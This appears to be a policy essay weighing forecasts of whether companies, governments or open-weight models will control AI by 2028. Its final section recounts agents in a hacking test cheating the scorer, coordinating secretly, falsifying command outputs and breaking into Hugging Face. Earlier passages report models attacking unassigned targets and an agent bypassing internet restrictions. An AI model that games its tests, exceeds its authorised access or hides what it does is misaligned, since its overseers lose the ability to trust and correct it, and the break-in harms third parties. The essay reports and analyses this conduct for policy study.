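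A small team can still make important findings if it gets access. The British institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The institute depended on OpenAI for that access, and it published the result more than three weeks after the launch. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That would give outsiders a much earlier view, but the companies could withdraw the access because it is voluntary.

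A government that knows little about AI can still hold a veto over it, though it would struggle to run a research programme. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug it would not know how to invent until the manufacturer supplies convincing evidence. An AI regulator with the legal power to do so could put the same burden of proof on developers. Officials can also demand documents, and the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about safety incidents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

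Companies also have limited knowledge of what their own models do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had privileged access to everything the agents did, but it worked out only on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Nat Purser, who works for a research institute that favours compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Executives may therefore make the final decision to release a model without knowing what it will do afterwards.

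### Decisions the companies have already made

Companies restricted, delayed or stopped their own work several times in 2026 without a public order. Each case supports the forecast only to the extent that the company would have done the same without pressure from officials. A company that yields to a threat nobody has carried out, like the one in the invented case of the sixty-day delay, can look the same as a company that decides freely.

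In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected users for fear of misuse, and it seems to have made that decision fairly independently of the government. President Trump did not create the voluntary review framework until June, so Anthropic had no official process to satisfy. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which gave the company a reason to avoid further conflict. But Anthropic had defied the Pentagon in that dispute, so fear of officials is less likely to explain the restriction.

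OpenAI's limits on Astra are harder to interpret, because both its own rules and the prospect of government intervention gave it reason to impose them, and no public evidence shows which mattered more. On 1 September the company classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and reserved the full hacking features for a small group of testers. OpenAI wrote the scale and rated the model itself. But by then every developer had seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June over hacking concerns. The White House had also asked OpenAI to delay an earlier model, GPT-5.6, according to Kommersant's *FT*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. OpenAI's executives could easily guess how Washington would react to an unrestricted hacking tool.

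Later in September OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. Ordinary commercial caution is enough to explain the decision, even though the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day after the report. Few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI would face lawsuits if one did serious damage.

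The training pauses matter more because they concern the decision to build a model, while the June framework covers only release. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company announced a broader pause in the training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

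No official set the length of these pauses or the conditions for ending them, so in that sense they are strong evidence of company control. But they followed embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI had good reason to expect questions from Congress. Each executive could also stop only their own company, not the whole industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model of its own.

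OpenAI's decision about Cursor is the example with the least government involvement. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end the coding tool's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Musk's SpaceX had just bought Cursor, and Musk's AI company competes with OpenAI. No public evidence suggests that any official wanted the cut-off. OpenAI did not want to supply a competitor, and a developer of closed models can cut one off whenever its contracts allow. The effect on Cursor may be limited, though, because it had already built one of its own models on the open-weight Kimi.

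The argument that companies act independently of the US government is therefore strongest where the government had little at stake, as with Cursor, or had not yet set up a review, as with Mythos. This argument is much harder to make after June, because every developer could adjust its plans without waiting for a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### Lobbying and elections

Companies that can shape what officials want may not need to resist them. Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to filings summarised by Infobae. Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure is not strictly comparable. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of the year and Anthropic $3.53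 million, nearly three times Anthropic's earlier level. These sums are ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Financial Times that the companies were arguing for government support of the industry as much as against regulation. They want help with data centres and a say in how the government tests new models. If they succeed, they may find it easier to build and their profits will improve, but they will also depend more on the state, which weakens the case that they will keep control.

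They spent far more on the elections. Two networks of political committees dominated the spending. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The main committee of Public First, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was therefore wrong about the election campaigns when he complained in October that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation.

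NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the November results. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed for Congress won. Public First had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. The two networks also largely withdrew after the primaries. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

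The industry's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in the state. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. The side with less AI money won, so money alone cannot explain the result, though other politicians may well have taken his defeat as a warning. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat that her party expected to hold.

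Individual donors fared no better in the general election. Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In Texas and Ohio, the winning Democratic candidates for governor and senator campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. Republicans lost ground across the country for many reasons, so the results do not show how many votes AI changed. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but they did not yet rank it among the issues that decided their votes, according to HR NEWS.

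Despite the companies' election spending, many members of the Congress elected in November want to restrain them, and some Democrats have already promised subpoenas. But the companies can keep much of their freedom without a friendly majority. President Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry and has encouraged it to police itself, AP reports. His veto can protect the companies through the end of 2028 unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides him. Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

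## The forecast that open models will spread control

Some forecasters expect open diffusion, the spread of AI through published weights to unsupervised users, to put most AI capabilities beyond the control of both companies and governments by the end of 2028. This could happen even if companies kept full control of their own models.

The argument for this forecast starts with the claim that at least one developer will keep publishing the weights of capable models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. To prevent all such releases, a government would have to stop every capable developer in the world.

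Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Even if governments halted every release in 2027, the models of 2026 would stay in circulation. The capabilities available for download can therefore hardly shrink, and they can grow even without new releases because users keep training the old models further. Running the models also becomes cheap enough for ordinary organisations. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026), an article on a report by the software foundation Mozilla, says the price of GPT-4-class performance fell 50-fold in three years.

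If all this holds, rules that cover only a few frontier developers become much less effective. Suppose a law requires OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to refuse certain questions about viruses. Someone they turn away can wait until an open-weight model has the same ability and then remove its safeguards, so the law would delay that person but not stop them.

### Three versions of the forecast

Control could spread in three quite different ways, and good evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

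| Version | What must be true | What need not be true |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers gain a way out | An open model does the buyer's own tasks well enough, at a price that justifies switching | The open model matches the best closed one |
| Countries gain AI that no foreign supplier can switch off | The state has the weights, and chips, power and staff at home | The public has the same weights |
| Dangerous abilities reach anyone | An open model has the ability, and somebody removes its safeguards and can act on its answers | Many people use the model |

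The startup Lindy has already moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. A closed developer that raises prices or forbids a legitimate use now risks losing the customer. In September OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper versions of their flagship models, a sign of a price war with Chinese rivals, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting. Many buyers still need a hosting company to run an open model, but several hosts can offer the same model, so none has as much power over a customer as the only supplier of a closed model.

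A country might want its own copy of a model because of orders like the one Anthropic received in June. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it the same day, while a ministry with an open-weight model on its own servers could have kept working. Such a copy gives power to the state that owns the servers, not to its citizens. It also secures access only to the model the country already has, so to get a better one, the country must train it or wait for Alibaba or another developer to release one.

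Dangerous abilities can spread without any market for them, since one competent group with one copy of a model may be enough. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training by training it further for harmless purposes. Even so, someone who learns from a model how to make a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

The American telecoms company AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year, according to Infostart. Price matters a great deal to AT&T because it processes 45 billion tokens (small pieces of text that models read and write) a day. Its shift is good evidence that large buyers can depend less on companies that sell closed models. It doesn't show whether open models help people make bioweapons, and AT&T is still just as subject to US law. Measures of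 adoption can also miss serious misuse, since a gang that used an open model to break into banks would barely affect them.

### How much people use open models

Downloads are the broadest measure of how widely open models are used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion of these, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen family. American models had 723 million and European models 163 million.

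But downloads are an imprecise measure of use, because each one records only a request for a file. Automated software tests may download the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads it once and runs it on thousands of machines is counted once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that Hugging Face's public counts are also less precise than its internal data, which remove duplicates. Above all, about three-quarters of the downloads are of small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Their popularity shows that open AI is widespread, but not that its users have anything close to frontier ability.

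Routing services, which pass developers' requests to the models they choose, record actual use. The largest body of public data comes from OpenRouter. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, about 29 times as many as a year before, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six Chinese models among the nine most popular accounted for 111 trillion of them. Not all Chinese models are open, but in June Tunguz, an investor who blogs about software, found that open-weight models had 69 per cent of the OpenRouter volume he could classify.

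OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the position of open models. They leave out ChatGPT, Gemini and everything that customers buy directly from a developer or cloud company. Dataconomy reports that some of the volume came from free promotions. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that open models lead in tokens but not in the number of requests. Tokens from open models also bring in less money. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60 per cent as cheap Chinese models spread.

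Company data show the same rapid growth from a low base. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open models' share of business traffic rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November in an index published by Databricks, which sells data and AI software. On a routing service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, their share rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August, according to Infostart. Both companies serve software developers, who can switch models more easily than banks or hospitals can.

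Surveys suggest that companies still rely more on closed models than on open ones. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that open models handled 13 per cent of companies' AI work, down from 19 per cent six months before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in January 2026 that more than a third of 100 technology chiefs at large companies preferred closed models, and that this preference was growing. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, so neither is neutral, and both surveys predate most of this year's growth. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, found in 2026 that 57 per cent of large enterprises used open models and 73 per cent used closed ones. Just over half of the organisations that use open models have put them into production.

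All such surveys rely on respondents knowing which models they run. In September, 27 per cent of the enterprises that answered the question could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, according to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports on a Capgemini survey in which 58 per cent of the 259 executives who answered a question about their mix of models expected to use open-weight models more.

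Scientific papers are a useful check because researchers have to name their tools. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for models that researchers had used and not just mentioned. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, 44 per cent used an open-weight one in the first half of 2026. Much of the growth in open-weight use came from China. After statistical adjustment, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37 per cent of papers from Chinese institutions and 9 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Llama and Mistral, the best-known Western families, lost share. Researchers in China who pick Qwen over GPT may be doing so because it is Chinese rather than because it is open.

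Government use of open models is the hardest to measure, since an agency that runs a model on isolated machines creates no public traffic. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) points out that a US agency could run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on a classified network without dealing with OpenAI. It also describes European governments that wanted to inspect a model's weights and keep their data at home, and Germany's Aleph Alpha designed its models to allow both. These examples show that governments can use open models and want to, but the best-documented government uses of frontier AI, such as the National Security Agency's work with Mythos, involve closed models.

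As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that many buyers have an alternative to closed models. The evidence that states have become independent is much weaker, and adoption figures cannot settle the question of dangerous abilities.

### Why developers publish weights, and why they might stop

Training a capable model costs millions of dollars or more, so a company that gives one away normally expects to gain something else. The forecast depends on those gains lasting until the end of 2028.

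Chinese developers gain users and a reputation abroad by publishing their models. Publication also suits a company that is short of chips, because foreign hosts can serve the model on their own machines. But users do not necessarily pay. Yicai Global reports that Chinese companies struggle to make money from their traffic, and that foreign rivals remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks. A developer with a model good enough to sell might therefore keep it closed. Lambert, who has talked to most of the leading Chinese developers, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects in May 2026 that the larger corporations, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are also more cautious about safety and security. The Chinese government could decide for all of these developers whether they can publish their models.

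The effect of one company's withdrawal would depend on the company. Several Chinese developers have held the lead at different times since 2025 among the large models popular on OpenRouter, so others could probably replace any one of them. Alibaba would be much harder to replace, because its Qwen models account for about four-fifths of all downloads of Chinese models, and developers based 69 per cent of new altered models on Qwen in February 2026.

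Nvidia's motive for releasing open models looks the most durable. It sells chips to closed developers, open developers and governments, and free models give more people a reason to buy chips. Its Nemotron models and Google's Gemma have helped revive American open models, according to Interconnects. Nvidia might lose interest if the most popular open models ran mainly on a competitor's chips, or if its biggest customers, some of which sell closed models, objected strongly enough. Neither seems likely to make it stop releasing open models altogether by 2028.

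Meta shows how quickly a company's policy on open models can change. It began publishing its Llama models in February 2023, and it could afford to because it earns its money from advertising. In March 2026 Grogan called Meta's commitment to open weights "undiminished". The next month Meta launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged Washington to lower the barriers to open models (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). Meta now seems willing to publish some models and keep others closed. Llama had lost many of its users before Muse Spark launched. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero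 a year later, though their data covered only the ten most popular models each month.

Mistral, a French developer, attracts customers and investors who do not want Europe to depend on American suppliers. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in the company in September 2025. But few people now build on Mistral's models. European models were the basis for 58 per cent of new altered models in January 2024 and 4 per cent in February 2026. Mistral could also satisfy a European ministry by giving it the weights under contract, without publishing them.

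OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 by saying that capable open models from the United States would help "expand democratic AI rails". Before the release, it trained versions that refused nothing, as an attacker might, and judged the risk acceptable. It released GPT-5 the same month but kept it closed.

A developer can win users, sell chips or promote its country's technology by publishing a good model, while keeping its best one private so that it still has something to charge for. Some developers will therefore very probably keep publishing models through 2028, but they have much less reason to publish their most capable ones.

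### Open weights as a tool of the state

In a preprint dated 9 March 2026, Grogan makes the boldest case that control is leaving the AI companies. He declares an end to the era of companies built on selling access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. He argues that open models have caught up for most purposes, so companies can no longer charge a premium for access. He relies heavily on DeepSeek's R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. He thinks value will move to whoever has private data, working products and customers' trust.

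Grogan's political argument starts with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The day after the government cut Anthropic off in February, OpenAI announced an agreement with very similar restrictions. Grogan infers that officials objected less to the restrictions than to a supplier that could change its terms or withdraw its service. Officials may also have disliked Anthropic. An open-weight model removes the dependence on a supplier, because a government that has the file can train the model on secret data in a sealed network and nobody can take it away. He therefore regards open weights as a tool of state control.

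The economic half of this forecast looks weaker now than when it was made. The $6 million figure leaves out the research and failed experiments that came before the final training run. By Grogan's own account, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Customers would not pay that much if free models met the same needs. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts business spending on AI at $177 billion in 2026, more than four times the previous year's total. Open models can process a large share of the world's tokens while closed developers keep growing.

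The political half of the argument explains well why a state would want weights, but a state can want them without wanting the public to have them. Grogan expects the most capable systems to end up in classified programmes, which fits the forecast of government control at least as well as the forecast that open models will spread control. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos also counts against his argument. The agency was using Anthropic's closed model three months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, presumably because no open model could do the job.

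Grogan's comparison with encryption supports the case for open diffusion more. The US government tried to keep strong encryption under its control and failed when open-source software spread it too widely. But anyone could run that software on an ordinary computer and it stayed useful for years, while a large AI model needs expensive hardware and falls behind better models within months.

### The dispute over AI 2027

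*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a 2025 forum post, criticizes forecasts of government control for mostly ignoring open models. It notes that AI 2027 uses the term "open source" only once, in an aside about activists. Aschenbrenner does discuss open models, but expects them to fall far behind because the leading companies no longer publish their methods.

The post's best argument is that AI 2027 overlooks what its own dates imply about open models. In the scenario, testers find in February 2028 that a new model can plan the release of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, anyone could download that ability in February 2029, yet the scenario never mentions this. The scenario's February 2027 model, which hacks nearly as well as the best humans, is more relevant to a forecast that ends in December 2028, because the same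 lag would put an open equivalent in early 2028. The post was weaker on motives, since it described Meta as "extremely ideologically committed" to open releases.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that a minor developer might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though he thought this far from guaranteed. By then, in his scenario, superintelligent systems would be working for the government and the economy, and they would probably detect a terrorist group that used the older model. If an attack happened anyway, they would know how to limit the damage. He said he was not confident of this. Another remark in the discussion was that a year's delay during an explosion of AI progress would make open models irrelevant.

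The main objection to the forecast is that a second-best model available to everyone may give nobody much power if whoever has the best model wins the contests that matter. Lambert's observations in May give this objection some support. He thought that no open model had yet matched what Claude Opus 4.5 could do as a coding agent in December 2025. He also did not expect an open equivalent of Mythos during 2026, because the Chinese developers lacked the computing power. He expected open models to specialise in cheap, automated work, while revenue from the best closed agents would pay for the next generation.

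The objection matters mainly when users of open models are in direct contest with someone who has a better model. AT&T doesn't need a better model than its rivals to process routine work, so buyers like it can still switch to open models even if those stay a year behind. A country with a second-best model can keep its tax office running when a foreign supplier cuts it off, but it might still lose a cyber conflict with a country that has the best one.

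The harm that a model's dangerous abilities can do depends on the protection that defenders have. Somebody else's better model reduces the danger from a virus only if it has already helped to produce a vaccine or catch the attacker. Kokotajlo's answer assumes that superintelligence will be guarding the world by 2028. If progress is slower, many possible targets will have no such protection, and a hacker with a year-old open model could still break into a hospital that has not updated its software.

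## The forecast that control will be divided, or held by no one

Some forecasters expect no single group to control AI at the end of 2028. Officials and a few companies might jointly guard the strongest models while everyone else runs weaker ones. The US and Chinese governments might decide which other countries get good models. AI systems might also sometimes act without anyone's direction, and nobody would be in control while they did.

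Control over AI will almost certainly be divided in some way in 2028, because companies and the users of open models already make different decisions. A forecast of divided control is therefore informative only if the forecaster specifies who will make which decisions.

### Strong models under guard, weaker ones in circulation

In the summer of 2026, the US government and Anthropic improvised a division of control based on how capable each model was. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey preprint, describes what followed the June order. On 26 June, a further letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos, which was otherwise restricted to approved US institutions. Fable 5 returned to foreign customers on 1 July with tighter guardrails. Meanwhile, anyone could download weaker models from Alibaba and other developers.

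A permanent version would need the guarded models to stay well ahead of the downloadable ones. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with the best closed models. On 41 hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of access, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. But it also completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The gap was real, though some of what officials wanted to guard was already available to download. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap is smaller for an ordinary customer.)

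Governments could try to preserve the gap by forbidding developers to publish models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but a fixed limit would weaken as training methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer at the end of 2028 would need an eighth of the compute required for the same performance two years earlier. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would block more harmless models.

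For control to be joint, the guards would also have to share the decisions, and neither side could win every serious disagreement. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it, which looks more like a government veto than joint control.

### Five scenarios from Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has mapped several ways control could be divided. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios, each with two endings, that differ in how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. In the centre's *The future of AI*, progress is fast if AI automates AI research, leading towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. Progress is gradual if it levels off and leaves narrower tools. Development is centralised if a single actor dominates and decentralised if several compete, though most of the scenarios fall between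 these extremes.

| Scenario | Progress and development | Who has control around the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual; many developers | Users of cheap local models, alongside the biggest companies. In the darker ending, hackers run altered models that nobody can recall, and governments ban the publication of large new ones |
| Big AI | Steady; three US companies dominate | The companies. In the darker ending, they make governments drop rules by threatening to withdraw their services |
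| Diplomacy | Fast; a few companies under growing supervision | Governments and companies together, after an AI agent escapes |
| Arms Race | Fast; state-backed projects in the US and China | The two governments, either at war or under an uneasy truce |
| Take-off | Fastest; two national champions that also publish open models | Executives who increasingly follow their own AI's advice |

The darker ending of Big AI shows the difference between formal authority and practical power. The EU tries to tighten its data rules, and the three companies warn that they may leave the European market. The EU keeps all its legal powers but backs down, because European businesses cannot work without the companies. The threat works only because customers have no alternative, whereas in 2026 open models were giving many customers an alternative.

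In the darker ending of Plateau, control changes hands so quickly that a forecaster would name a different winner in January 2028 than in December 2028. A research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open model in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. By mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have banned the publication of models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and closed developers are selling protection to frightened small businesses.

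The think tank wrote the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them, and does not predict which will happen, but some of their dates have passed. In Plateau, investment dries up by late 2026, but the biggest technology companies were still spending heavily on data centres then. In Arms Race, China's developers stop publishing weights in the second half of 2026, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July. The US project in Arms Race is secret, so its apparent absence is weaker evidence against that scenario.

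### Countries that depend on foreign models

Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, meaning the United States and China, and dependent states, meaning everyone else. The two producers own most of the computing power for frontier AI and account for all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. A producer state can use this position to deny a country access or set conditions on it. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a framework to build a huge data-centre campus.

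Dependence is a security problem as well as a commercial one. A country that loses access to the best models can no longer use them to defend its networks, while its attackers may still have open-weight models or use closed ones through fraudulent accounts. In June the order also affected businesses that used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms, so buying from a different supplier did not help them.

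The EU has the money to reduce this dependence but probably not to end it by 2028. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and to start four or five data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. Europe would import its chips and run them on electricity that costs industry roughly twice as much as in the United States. The EU can regulate companies that sell in its market, but it cannot make the US government grant a licence. After the June order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

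The United Kingdom has strong researchers but no frontier developer of its own, since Alphabet owns the London-based DeepMind. The government has committed £2 billion to increase public compute twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can pay for servers, skilled staff and good testing, but spending cannot guarantee continued access to American models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider the remaining risk mainly diplomatic.

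India has focused less on matching the most advanced models. The government supports models such as Sarvam, which are trained on Indian languages and used in health and education. If Washington cut India off, those services could continue, but Indian companies that had built American models into their work would be in trouble. India also relies on foreign capital and chips, including for a supercomputer that the Emirates financed.

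Running an open-weight model on domestic servers would partly protect a dependent state. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than training a frontier model. It also requires substantial hardware. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Even then, the state's attackers might be using a better model.

The main objection is that the June order may have been a one-off. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back in less than three weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. They also point to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny access to GPS led Europe to build its own system, Galileo. That precedent helps explain why allies want alternatives, but it is weaker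 evidence that they can have them, because a frontier model needs replacing far sooner than a satellite system, and at a higher cost each time. It is therefore much safer to predict that dependent states will still be dependent at the end of 2028 than to predict that producers will often exploit that dependence, since the second prediction rests largely on one episode.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

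A month before the order, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a forecast about countries, with two scenarios for a year by which the company expects AI to have transformative effects. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models through distillation, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Washington fails to act and Chinese models trail by only a few months. They also win customers in poorer countries, because they are cheap and customers can run them on their own premises.

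This is a conditional forecast, and Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario. The argument depends on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also argues that a lead in chips produces a lead in ideas, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods. But Chinese developers stayed close despite the shortage, which Anthropic attributes largely to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. If Anthropic underrates those developers' ingenuity, closing these routes will gain America less time than the company expects.

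Anthropic would profit from all three policies it recommends. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its product from imitation, and promoting American AI abroad brings it customers. Some buyers have already left Claude for cheaper Chinese models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the paper's timing "no coincidence". The company's interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell models, though it doesn't make the forecast false.

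The paper leaves open who would control AI inside the United States. In the favourable scenario, democracies set the rules for AI, but every leading developer is American. The June order cut off democratic allies along with everyone else, so an American lead could leave France about as dependent on the United States as Brazil.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Control can also lapse without passing to anyone else, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an institute that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents'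 written reasoning.

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents had to break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. Each agent worked in a separate, supposedly isolated environment. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board on a shared internal system after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there, and they found a way to cheat on any task by working out how the test generated its codes.

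The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to disguise what they had done. Some ended their own runs just to learn how the scorer reacted and report back to the others. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained deliberately false records of what a command had returned, although the ones the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

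This cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found login credentials for the site and later a way to obtain files it should not have had. Within hours, hundreds of others were using the same method. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. The later investigation found that they were more often trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

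*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its own agents were responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they were already invalid. It then moved to contain the agents. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI promises to improve containment, monitoring, incident response and alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends). Greenblatt notes that the agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards and planned fixes from the investigation. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's word that it could contain a similar group of agents now.

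This is strong evidence that a developer can fail to control agents on its own machines. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. But the test was unusual because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that the public could not use.

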